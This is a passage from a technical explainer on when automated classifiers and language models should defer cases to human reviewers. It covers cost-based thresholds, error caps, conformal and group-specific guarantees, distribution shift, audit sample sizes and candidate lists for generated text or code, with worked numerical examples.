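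The formula gives the right threshold only if the confidence scores are calibrated. In *Optimizing the Error/Reject Trade-off for a Multi-expert System*, Cordelia, Foggia and colleagues combined five classifiers of handwritten digits and looked for the best threshold on a reliability scale from 0 to 1. They also counted a gain for each right answer. With their largest error penalty, the formula gives a threshold of 0.79 for a calibrated score, but the best threshold on their scale was at least 0.997. An operator with uncalibrated scores can likewise try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total penalty.

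### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every declined case, whatever happens to it next. A reviewer's mistakes also cost something, and they are more common on some cases than on others. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, define the cost of consulting an expert as a fee plus the expected loss from the expert's own errors. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, a review then costs *c* + *E*(1 − *h*), and the system should defer if

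*E*(*h* − *p*) > *c*

Review is worthwhile when the cost of an error, multiplied by the gain in the chance of a right answer, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs 0.40 and the gain is 0.20, it takes five reviews, costing 2 in total, to avoid one error on average, so an error has to cost more than 2.

The value of *h* has to account for everything that can go wrong in a review, including missing answers and selection errors. The table applies the rule to the worked example from the first section, in which the first 30% of cases go to review and a higher threshold adds another 20%. The interface is strict, and the imperfect reviewer chooses wrongly in 15% of the cases where the correct answer is listed.

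| Cases and reviewer | Model right | Reviewer right | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30%, perfect reviewer | 45% | 80% | 1.1 |
| First 30%, imperfect reviewer | 45% | 68% | 1.7 |
| Next 20%, perfect reviewer | 90% | 96% | 6.7 |
| Next 20%, imperfect reviewer | 90% | 82% | never |

In the last row, the reviewer is worse than the model, so the gain from deferral is negative. Multiplying it by a higher loss makes it more negative, so no loss, however high, justifies sending those cases to that reviewer.

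This also limits how high the threshold should go. The rule can be rewritten as *p* < *h* − *c*/*E*. For a perfect reviewer, the threshold approaches 1 as errors become more expensive. For a reviewer who is right on 90% of all kinds of case, it approaches 0.90 and stops there:

| Cost of an error | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, reviewer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
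| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.896 |

The limit applies only when all errors carry the same loss. In the melanoma example, a reviewer who was right 95% of the time would be less accurate than a model that was right 97% of the time. But if the reviewer's only mistakes were unnecessary biopsies, the loss from consulting them would be 0.45 (0.40 + 0.05), compared with 0.97 for the model's best answer.

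### Film recommendations and household robots

Varshney and Baral describe setting the threshold as a trade-off between the risk an application can tolerate and the effort of choosing from the candidates. They suggest a low threshold for film recommendations and a high one for household robots. They call both applications "tolerant", evidently by mistake, since the advice makes sense only if robots are the intolerant case.

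The advice for films follows from the cost rule. On SQuAD, their system needed about seven reviews for each error avoided, so review would be worthwhile only if avoiding one error were worth more than seven reviews. Avoiding a poor film suggestion probably isn't worth that much, unless choosing between two titles takes almost no effort. Cordelia and colleagues describe another tolerant use, in which people will process all the output by hand afterwards. It may then be better for the system to label everything, even with more mistakes. Their example of an intolerant use is screening medical images for early cancer, where a high rejection rate is acceptable if it keeps errors low.

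For robots, a high threshold is reasonable but may not be enough, because some lists will still lack the correct answer. In the worked example, 6.8% of lists lack it, so at least that share of cases would be wrong even if every case went to a perfect reviewer who had to choose from the list. An application that can tolerate errors in only 1% of cases would need another change, such as a different model, longer lists or letting the reviewer give an answer that isn't listed.

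A high threshold can also make an intolerant application less safe. If the imperfect reviewer in the example had to check every case and still chose wrongly 15% of the time when the correct answer was listed, more than 20% of all cases would end in error, compared with 20% for the model alone. People would probably do better on the easy cases, but an operator needs to measure this before raising the threshold. A robot must also do something while it waits for an answer, so deferral protects people only if the robot can stop safely.

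### Three ways to state the goal

It is often hard to put a price on an error. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a mistake and the cost of declining may come in different units, such as injuries and minutes. They compare three ways to state what a system should achieve:

- **Minimum cost.** The operator sets the cost of declining a case and minimises the total cost.
- **A cap on error.** The operator sets the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases and automates as many cases as possible.
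- **A cap on deferrals.** The operator sets the smallest share of cases the system must handle alone and minimises the error rate among them.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form for all three. The system accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and declines those above it, and only the value of the threshold differs. If many cases fall on the threshold, the system may have to accept some of them at random to meet a cap exactly.

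Suppose 1,000 cases fall into five groups of 200, with model error rates of 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 60%. For the minimum-cost goal, suppose also that each error costs 4, each review costs 0.40 and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Goal | Cases sent to a person | Error among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | 400 | 4.0% |
| Error of at most 5% | 360 | 5.0% |
| At most 250 deferrals | 250 | 7.2% |

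All three goals send the whole 60% group to a person, but they differ in how they treat the 20% group. The minimum-cost rule defers all of it, since a 20% chance of an error that costs 4 is worse than a review. The cap on error lets the system accept 40 of these cases, because the safer groups bring the average down. Each of those 40 patients has a 20% risk of a wrong answer, although the service advertises 5%. An intolerant application may therefore need a limit on the risk of each accepted case as well as on the average.

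Minimizing total cost suits routine work where a business can price both errors and reviews, such as matching invoices to orders. A cap on deferrals suits a team of fixed size, such as content moderators, who can review only a limited number of cases a day. A cap on error suits uses where a regulator or a hospital has decided how much risk is acceptable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) applies a cap on error to compare language models, measuring the share of questions each model can keep at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The paper illustrates the idea with two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but predictably fails at night, while the other is better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because a person can take over at night.

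In a system with a reviewer, an intolerant application should cap the remaining risk rather than the error among accepted cases. In the worked example, the error among accepted cases is 5%, but the remaining risk with the imperfect reviewer is 13.1%.

### Choosing a threshold from held-out cases

A threshold that kept errors below 5% in a test may not do so in use, because the operator picked it for how well it did on those test cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this problem for a trained model with a confidence score, where only the threshold is left to choose.

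Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, propose a simple recent version, named after the "linear expectation constraints" it relies on. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled cases that it did not see in training, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list, counting the cases so far and the errors among them.
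4. Find the last point at which the number of errors plus one is no more than the permitted error rate times the number of cases. The confidence at that point is the threshold.
5. If there is no such point, defer everything.

Counting one extra error makes the method slightly cautious. At a 5% limit, the system could accept 700 of the held-out cases if they contained at most 34 errors, because the extra error brings the total to 35, which is 5% of 700. With no errors, it would need at least 20 accepted cases. If new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is then at most 5%.

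Wang and colleagues compared LEC with two older methods, which calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate and keep that bound below the limit. One uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and the other uses the looser Hoeffding bound. The table shows the share of a model's correct answers on TriviaQA that each method could accept when the error limit is 5%.

| Model | LEC | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
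|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 24% | no threshold found |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 62% | no threshold found |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.96% | 99.35% | 95.03% |

LEC accepts more answers partly because its guarantee is weaker. A confidence bound keeps the true error rate below the limit for most of the held-out samples an operator might have drawn, such as 95%. LEC keeps only the average error rate across those samples below the limit. In one test on another dataset, the error rate averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits, so close to the 5% limit that many individual splits probably exceeded it. That is acceptable in a tolerant application. A hospital that will draw one sample and use one threshold for a year would be safer with a confidence bound.

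The meaning of an error limit also depends on how errors are defined. For TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6 on an automatic measure. The 5% limit therefore applies to errors as defined by that measure, and a person might judge some answers differently. LEC also stayed within the limit under a stricter test based on whether the two answers implied each other.

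Strict limits need a lot of data. For a limit of 0.1%, LEC needs at least 1,000 accepted cases with no errors. A 95% Clopper–Pearson bound needs about 3,000 error-free cases for a threshold fixed in advance. Someone has to label those cases correctly, which is difficult if experts disagree about more than one in a thousand.

A second model can handle some of the questions that would otherwise go to people. With a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B could accept 20.3% of questions alone. When it passed the questions it was uncertain about to Llama 3.1 8B, the two could accept 33.9%. Wang and colleagues had to set both thresholds together. Setting each separately at 5% broke the limit, probably because the second model received only the questions that were hard for the first.

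These guarantees do not cover the cases that reach a reviewer. To limit the total error, an operator could have reviewers answer the deferred cases in the held-out data. The operator could then choose a threshold on one half of the data and check the total error on the other half, much as READY did with an assumed reviewer.

### More than one threshold

A single threshold treats a confidence of 0.80 as equally trustworthy for every answer. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are exact. Suppose a model is overconfident about eczema, so that a score of 0.90 means an 80% chance of being right, and underconfident about psoriasis, so that 0.70 means the same chance. To accept every answer with at least an 80% chance of being right and defer the rest, an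 operator needs two separate thresholds, 0.90 for eczema and 0.70 for psoriasis.

Fumera and colleagues' method finds a threshold for each class under a cap on rejections. It starts with thresholds so low that the system accepts everything. At each step, it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per extra rejection. It stops when it reaches the cap or accuracy stops rising. The resulting thresholds may not be the best possible, but they beat a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20% in their test classifying farmland in optical and radar images.

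However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a dataset better than one can, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of using five. The problem is worse for rare classes, because an operator may have only a few labelled cases for setting their thresholds.

Separate thresholds are also useful when the model is well calibrated but some errors are worse than others. If the reviewer is perfect and each review carries a penalty of 0.40, an answer of "eczema" with a penalty of 2 if wrong needs a confidence of 0.80, while an answer of "harmless mole" with a penalty of 100 if wrong needs 0.996.

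When there are only two possible answers, this becomes a scheme with a lower and an upper threshold on one score. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) studied such a scheme for tasks like deciding whether two records describe the same person. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and a person reviews everything in between. If people can review only a limited number of cases, the two thresholds that maximise accuracy are equally far from 0.5, because a perfect reviewer prevents the most errors where the model is least certain.

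The lower and upper thresholds depend on the costs of different errors. If the reviewer is perfect, the system should accept a "no" when the probability of "yes" is below the review cost divided by the cost of a missed "yes". Suppose a review costs 1, a missed fraud costs 50 and a wrongly blocked payment costs 5. The lower threshold is then 1/50, or 0.02, and the upper one is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. The system would send a payment with a 3% chance of fraud to a person and automatically block one with an 85% chance.

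Muric and Minton aimed for a high F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. They did not work through cases where some errors do more harm than others. In simulations of 10,000 cases with scores clustered near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93. For their own record-matching system, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing less than 3% of cases.

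That second figure depends entirely on the model's own scores. Muric and Minton had no correct answers for the records, so they assumed that the scores were calibrated and that the reviewers made no mistakes. An overconfident model would produce an equally favorable estimate. They present the result as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real scores, and operators should treat it as one.

### Predicting where the reviewer will do better

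The cost rule for a fallible reviewer depends on *h* − *p*, the reviewer's chance of being right minus the model's, but a confidence threshold uses only *p*. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on one case and the reviewer has 62%, while on another case the model has 85% and the reviewer has 99%. A threshold of 0.80 sends the first case to the reviewer, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points, and accepts the model's answer on the second, where review would have raised it by 14.

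Learning to defer addresses this by using past cases to estimate how well each possible decision-maker will do on a new case, then sending the case to whichever has the lowest expected cost, including fees. Training requires past cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's answer, so it takes more data than setting a threshold. The estimates can go out of date if reviewers or their working conditions change.

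Montreuil and colleagues extend the method to choose what information the expert sees. For each case, the system picks an expert and at most one source of advice before receiving the advice. A source is worth using if it is expected to reduce the expert's loss by more than its fee. A candidate list could be a source.

To estimate the effect of advice, the method first predicts how often a reference expert fails without it. It then predicts how often each combination of expert and advice fails when the reference expert would have succeeded, and how often when the reference expert would have failed. Suppose a reviewer fails on 20% of cases alone. With a list, the reviewer fails on 10% of the cases they would otherwise have got right and on 60% of those they would have got wrong. The error rate with the list is

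0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.20

In every 100 cases, showing the list turns 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, so it isn't worth even a small fee. If the system could predict which cases the reviewer would get wrong alone, it could show the list only in those cases.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on checking factual claims and detecting fraud. At one setting of the fees, the average loss from errors and fees on the claims was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard way of training such systems. On the fraud data it was 0.253, compared with 0.258. These gains are small. The "experts" were language models and other software, and the training data included the same expert's answers to the same case with and without advice, which human reviewers can't provide.

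### Thresholds in face search

The same face recognition software can need very different thresholds for different uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, distinguishes two modes. In investigation mode, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores, and a person examines them. A detective with one photograph and plenty of time might work this way. In identification mode, the software returns only faces that score above a high threshold, so most searches for people who aren't in the database return nothing. This suits a camera at a busy entrance, where nobody could examine a list for every passer-by.

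In identification mode, a higher threshold sends fewer cases to a person, the opposite of its effect in the systems described so far. The software treats every search below the threshold as "no match", so the silent errors are people it fails to recognise. Even a high threshold leaves work for staff. If 100,000 people pass a camera each day and one in 1,000 triggers a false match, staff must deal with 100 false matches a day.

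A false match can get an innocent person stopped or accused, and reviewers of lookalike faces often pick the wrong one. The EU's AI Act therefore adds a second reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on an identification from a high-risk remote biometric system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people can come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

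The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if half of each person's mistakes involve faces so alike that they would fool anyone, both will confirm about 5.3%. The second check then prevents 4.7 errors in every 100 false matches. At a review cost of 0.40, it is worthwhile if a false identification costs more than about 8.5, as a wrongful arrest surely does. Requiring two confirmations also loses more true matches, 19% instead of 10% if each person independently rejects 10% of them.

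The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A police force could therefore be exempt even though its mistakes may be among the most serious. The rule also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

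## Does the measured risk hold on new data and for every group?

The methods for choosing a threshold in the last section work only if new cases resemble the old ones. Researchers call it distribution shift when they no longer do, for example because a clinic has bought a new camera. The threshold stays the same, but a confidence of 0.80 may no longer carry the same risk of error.

Suppose that after such a change the system in the worked example still sends 30% of cases to review, but the error rate among accepted cases rises from 5% to 10%, and the share of lists that lack the right answer rises from 20% to 30%. Even with a perfect reviewer, the remaining risk rises from 9.5% to 16% (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.30). The staff would not notice, because the same number of cases would reach them each day.

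Conformal lists are no safer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the lists contained the correct answer much less often than their target rate for most kinds of distorted image.

A change in how common each answer is can be enough to make a threshold unreliable. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) gives the example of a disease outbreak. Suppose 1% of patients had a disease when a clinic calibrated its model, and 10% have it now. The odds of disease have risen elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. A patient whom the model gives a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1/9, now has odds of 11/9, or a 55% chance. The system would still clear this patient with 90% confidence. Correcting the model's probabilities is simple, but it works only if the disease looks the same as before and someone can estimate how common it has become.

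### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that risk measured on one dataset may not hold on another. They trained a version of BERT on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions.

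On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer only 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers right. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 75%. The scores worked reasonably well when all the questions came from one source, but in the mixture the system accepted risky unfamiliar questions ahead of safer familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether an answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training data included an unfamiliar dataset, but not the one used in the test. The second model raised the share of questions answered to 56%, so examples of one kind of unfamiliar data can help with another. Deferring every unfamiliar question would have deferred many correct answers, because the original model still got 40% or more right on four of the five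 new datasets.

### Current models

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on choosing from a fixed set of options. Qwen3-4B was right 91% of the time on familiar tasks and 55% when sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 8 to 40 percentage points.

Extra training and rescaled scores made the models much better calibrated, but the thresholds still failed. The table shows how often the error rate among accepted answers exceeded a 10% limit in 27 tests, one for each combination of nine kinds of shifted data and three training runs.

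| Rule for accepting an answer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability above a certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal list with one item | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Learned score above a certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. With Qwen3-4B, about as many answers were accepted using this score as using the highest probability. A stricter threshold would not always have helped, because on two of the datasets even the most confident 5% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

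Saeed and colleagues also removed the right option from some questions, much as a new disease would be missing from a model's labels. With the highest-probability rule, both models accepted about 65% of these questions and got all of them wrong. A reviewer who could choose only from the listed options would have gotten the rest wrong too.

Larger models are also less accurate when irrelevant documents are mixed in with the relevant ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, with three runs each. Accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 89.4% with only the relevant documents, and from 67.5% to 80.5% with irrelevant ones added. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If so, a threshold on stated confidence could not separate right answers from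 wrong ones.

A system might do better to defer whenever the model uses up its search budget. GPT-5.6-sol did so on 20% of the questions in the cluttered folder, and was right on 44% of those compared with 88% of the rest. But the sample is small, and several of the paper's conclusions depend on how its automatic grader scored the answers.

The deferral rate may stay low even when most predictions are wrong. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite images with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, the systems accepted nearly every image and were right on about 15% of them. Neither rescaling the scores nor averaging several models solved the problem. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

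Operators can cause a shift themselves by changing the prompt. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3-4B and then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of answers accepted fell from 67% to 36%. Switching to a newer model carries a similar risk. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's previous-generation models.

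Thresholds sometimes carry over to new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the error rate close to its target on another. Operators need to label some of the new cases to know whether their own thresholds will carry over.

### What makes a confidence score useful?

A score can be badly calibrated and still rank cases well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. Still, in a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

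That ranking would help a mathematician decide what to try first. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures with estimates of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. The ranking would not help much with automation, because the model resolved only three of the eight conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%. The 71% is also a rough figure, because there were only nine successes in all.

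Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a model is right on a share *A* of all cases and accepts a share *c*, the accuracy of the ideal system's accepted answers is

1 if *c* ≤ *A*, and *A*/*c* if *c* > *A*

In the worked example, the model is right on 80% of cases and accepts 70%, so an ideal ranking would produce no silent errors. The actual error rate among accepted cases is 5%, a gap of 5 percentage points.

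Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five sources. Some cases are ambiguous even for the best possible model, and some models are too weak to learn the pattern. The score may rank cases in the wrong order. A small test sample adds random variation. The fifth source combines imperfect training with distribution shift.

Calibration does little to change how confidence scores rank cases. If rescaling turns every 0.9 into 0.7 and every 0.8 into 0.6, the ranking stays the same, so a system that defers the lowest-scoring 30% still defers the same cases. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate, can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100 it improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging can move individual cases up or down the ranking.

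To check whether the confidence score could be improved, an operator can train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the score does, the score is missing useful information. In Kamath and colleagues' test, passage length was one such piece of information. Applying the same rescaling to every score could not have separated a familiar question from an unfamiliar one when both scored 0.6.

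### One threshold, unequal errors

A service can meet its error target on average and miss it badly for one group of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One contains X-rays of patients who may have fluid around a lung. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

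Deferral helped some groups much more than others. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of the cases raised accuracy on accepted cases from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. As a result, the worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times the next worst group's to five times.

On a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system deferred more. This happens when a model is often confident and wrong about a group. Suppose it is confident about 50 of 100 patients and wrong on 30 of them, and unsure about the other 50 and wrong on 10. Its accuracy is 60% if it answers for everyone, but if it defers the unsure cases, its accuracy on the rest is 40%.

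Silent errors still fall in this example, from 40 to 30. The group has fewer errors overall if the reviewer gets fewer than 10 of the 50 deferred cases wrong. Jones and colleagues measured only the accepted cases, so their results show that silent errors are unequal across groups, but not whether the remaining risk is. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, deferral improved accuracy for every group. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

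### Lists that help some groups more

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested whether candidate lists help people equally across groups. In preregistered trials, 600 participants named people's occupations from photographs or biographies, or identified emotions in voice recordings. Some participants saw no list. The others saw one of three kinds, all designed to include the right answer about 90% of the time: ordinary conformal lists, conformal lists adjusted to reach 90% in every group, or lists built to have a set average length.

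The table shows how much the lists improved the odds of a right answer for the group that gained most, divided by the improvement for the group that gained least. A value of 1 means the two groups benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Ordinary lists | Equal list coverage | Set average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, four age groups | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, women and men | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
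| Voices, women and men | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Equalising list coverage across groups made the benefits less equal than ordinary lists did on all three tasks, because the method has to lengthen the lists for harder groups and people choose less well from long lists. On the photographs, it cut the largest difference in coverage between groups from 11.4 to 2.6 points but raised the largest difference in average list length from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Compared with having no list, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for older people, though the fall could be due to chance.

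Cresswell and colleagues recommend making list lengths equal instead, because differences in length were closely correlated with differences in benefit. For the biographies, however, the lists of set average length gave women and men average lengths that differed by only 0.01 labels, but the benefits were as unequal as with equal coverage.

Participants could also choose labels outside the list. If people had to choose from the list, they would be certain to err whenever it lacked the correct answer, and with equal list lengths this would happen more often in the harder group. An operator would do better to measure people's final accuracy in each group than to equalise list length or how often the list contains the answer.

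### What does a guarantee for every group cost?

Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group. Their method works as follows:

1. Arrange labelled cases in a tree, with all cases at the top, subjects below them and levels of difficulty within each subject.
2. Starting with the smallest groups, find the most permissive threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the error rate below the limit.
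3. Set the thresholds for larger groups using only the cases that the smaller groups' thresholds did not accept.
4. For a new case, try the most specific threshold first and then the broader ones. Defer the case if it passes none.

The method divides the 5% chance of failure among the groups, so that they all meet their limits at once with 95% confidence. With five groups, each bound must hold with 99% confidence. The version in the table reuses the same labelled cases at several levels, so its guarantee is only approximate. An exact version accepted up to 5.5 percentage points fewer questions.

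The results below are for school science questions with a 10% error limit, averaged over 500 random splits of the data.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred with one threshold | 15.1% | 30.5% |
| Deferred with group thresholds | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| Error among accepted, one threshold | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Error among accepted, group thresholds | 1.8% | 2.0% |

For Qwen, the guarantee adds 371 reviews per 1,000 questions and removes about 51 silent errors, so the model was wrong on about 14% of the extra deferred questions. A perfect reviewer would need about seven reviews to avoid each error. A reviewer who was right less than 86% of the time on those questions would increase the total number of errors.

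A single threshold failed when the mix of questions changed. After the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, but without the tree or the stricter confidence level, the error rate never exceeded the limit for either model. An operator who is mainly concerned about a change in the mix may not need the full method, whose 1.8% error rate is far below the limit.

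In this test, Salem and colleagues grouped by difficulty, using the model's own scores. When they used another model's scores instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. Neither version tests groups of people, such as patients of different ages.

### Auditing the accepted cases

Because reviewers label only the deferred cases, silent errors go uncounted unless someone also checks a random sample of accepted cases.

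Suppose a service wants to claim that fewer than 1% of its accepted answers are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 5% when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The service therefore has to check 299 cases and find no errors to support the claim with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, putting the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. If the audit finds one error, the service needs 473 cases, and if it finds two, 628. The service has to fix the sample size in advance, because checking more cases after each error until the result looks good would weaken the claim.

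A good system can fail such an audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A service that expects to be only slightly better than its target should plan an audit with a larger sample that permits some errors.

In the worked example, the check adds little work. A service with 1,000 cases a day accepts about 21,000 a month, and checking 299 of them adds ten cases a day to the 300 that reviewers already see. Making a separate claim for each of ten groups would take 2,990 cases. To be 95% sure that all ten claims hold together, the service would need 528 error-free cases from each group, or 5,280 in total.

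The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who misses half of them can support a claim of only about 2% from the same 299 cases. Having auditors answer before they see the model's prediction would help, because wrong suggestions often misled people in the earlier trials.

Some deferred cases also need an independent check, because the service's own records would not show when a strict list had left out the right answer.

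Between audits, an automatic alarm can detect some changes without labels. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each answer appeared among a model's last 50 predictions with how often it had appeared before. This caught 95% to 99% of the changes in class mix that alarms based on confidence had missed. This kind of alarm shows only that the predictions have changed, so the service still has to label new cases to find out whether more predictions are wrong. It may need many labelled cases before it can automate again. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions, a threshold based on 50 newly labelled examples let it answer 28% of the questions, and using 500 examples raised that to 70%.

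## How are candidates returned when the answer is text, code or an action?

An image classifier has a fixed set of labels, so a system can score each one and list the best. When a language model writes a medical report or a computer program, the number of possible texts is practically unlimited, so a system can consider only the few that it generates.

Two differently worded outputs may give the same answer, so showing both wastes a place on the list. Several different answers may also be acceptable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a soda, where either a Coke or a Sprite would do. In such cases, the answer counts as missing in the equation for the remaining risk only if the list contains no acceptable answer.

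Sometimes a request has more than one meaning. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) describes a test in which every question has two valid translations into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The person who wrote the question may be the only one who knows which meaning they intended, so a better model won't always remove the need to ask them.

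### Sampling and grouping

Systems usually build a list of open-ended answers as follows:

1. Generate many outputs, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Group the outputs that mean the same thing.
3. Score each group, for example by how many outputs it contains.
4. Show one output from each of the best groups.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, to generate 4,000 programs for each database question. They discarded programs that would not run and merged those that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases. They kept the 16 largest groups and scored each by its share of the samples.

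Grouping samples by meaning can change which answer comes first. Suppose 7 of 20 samples are identical copies of a wrong query, and the other 13 are a correct query written in five different ways, none of which appears more than four times. The wrong query comes first if only identical texts are counted together, but grouping the five versions of the correct query gives it 13 samples and moves it to first place.

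Merging queries because they return the same result on one database can combine queries that mean different things. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) gives the example of a question asking for the last year a team played in a certain league. One query finds the latest year in that league, while another finds the earliest year with the best cup result. Both return 2004, but only the first would give the right answer on other tables.

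Ordinary text can't be run like code to see what it does, so some systems compare the wording of candidates instead. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) used a measure of shared word sequences. Such a measure could treat "signs of fluid" and "no signs of fluid" as near-duplicates, and the system might then discard the correct one.

### What pass@k says about the reviewer

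Benchmarks often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* outputs is correct. If a model generates *n* outputs for a task and *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate, which *ProofGap* (2026) applies to computer-checked proofs, is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* are wrong. With eight outputs, two of them correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

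If a reviewer saw *k* outputs for every task and always chose a correct one when there was one, the success rate would be pass@*k*. The gap between pass@*k* and pass@1 is therefore the most a reviewer could gain by choosing from the list, and a reviewer who chose at random would gain nothing.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives these figures for current models on auditing tasks:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of two right | At least one of eight right | All eight right |
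|---|---|---|---|---|
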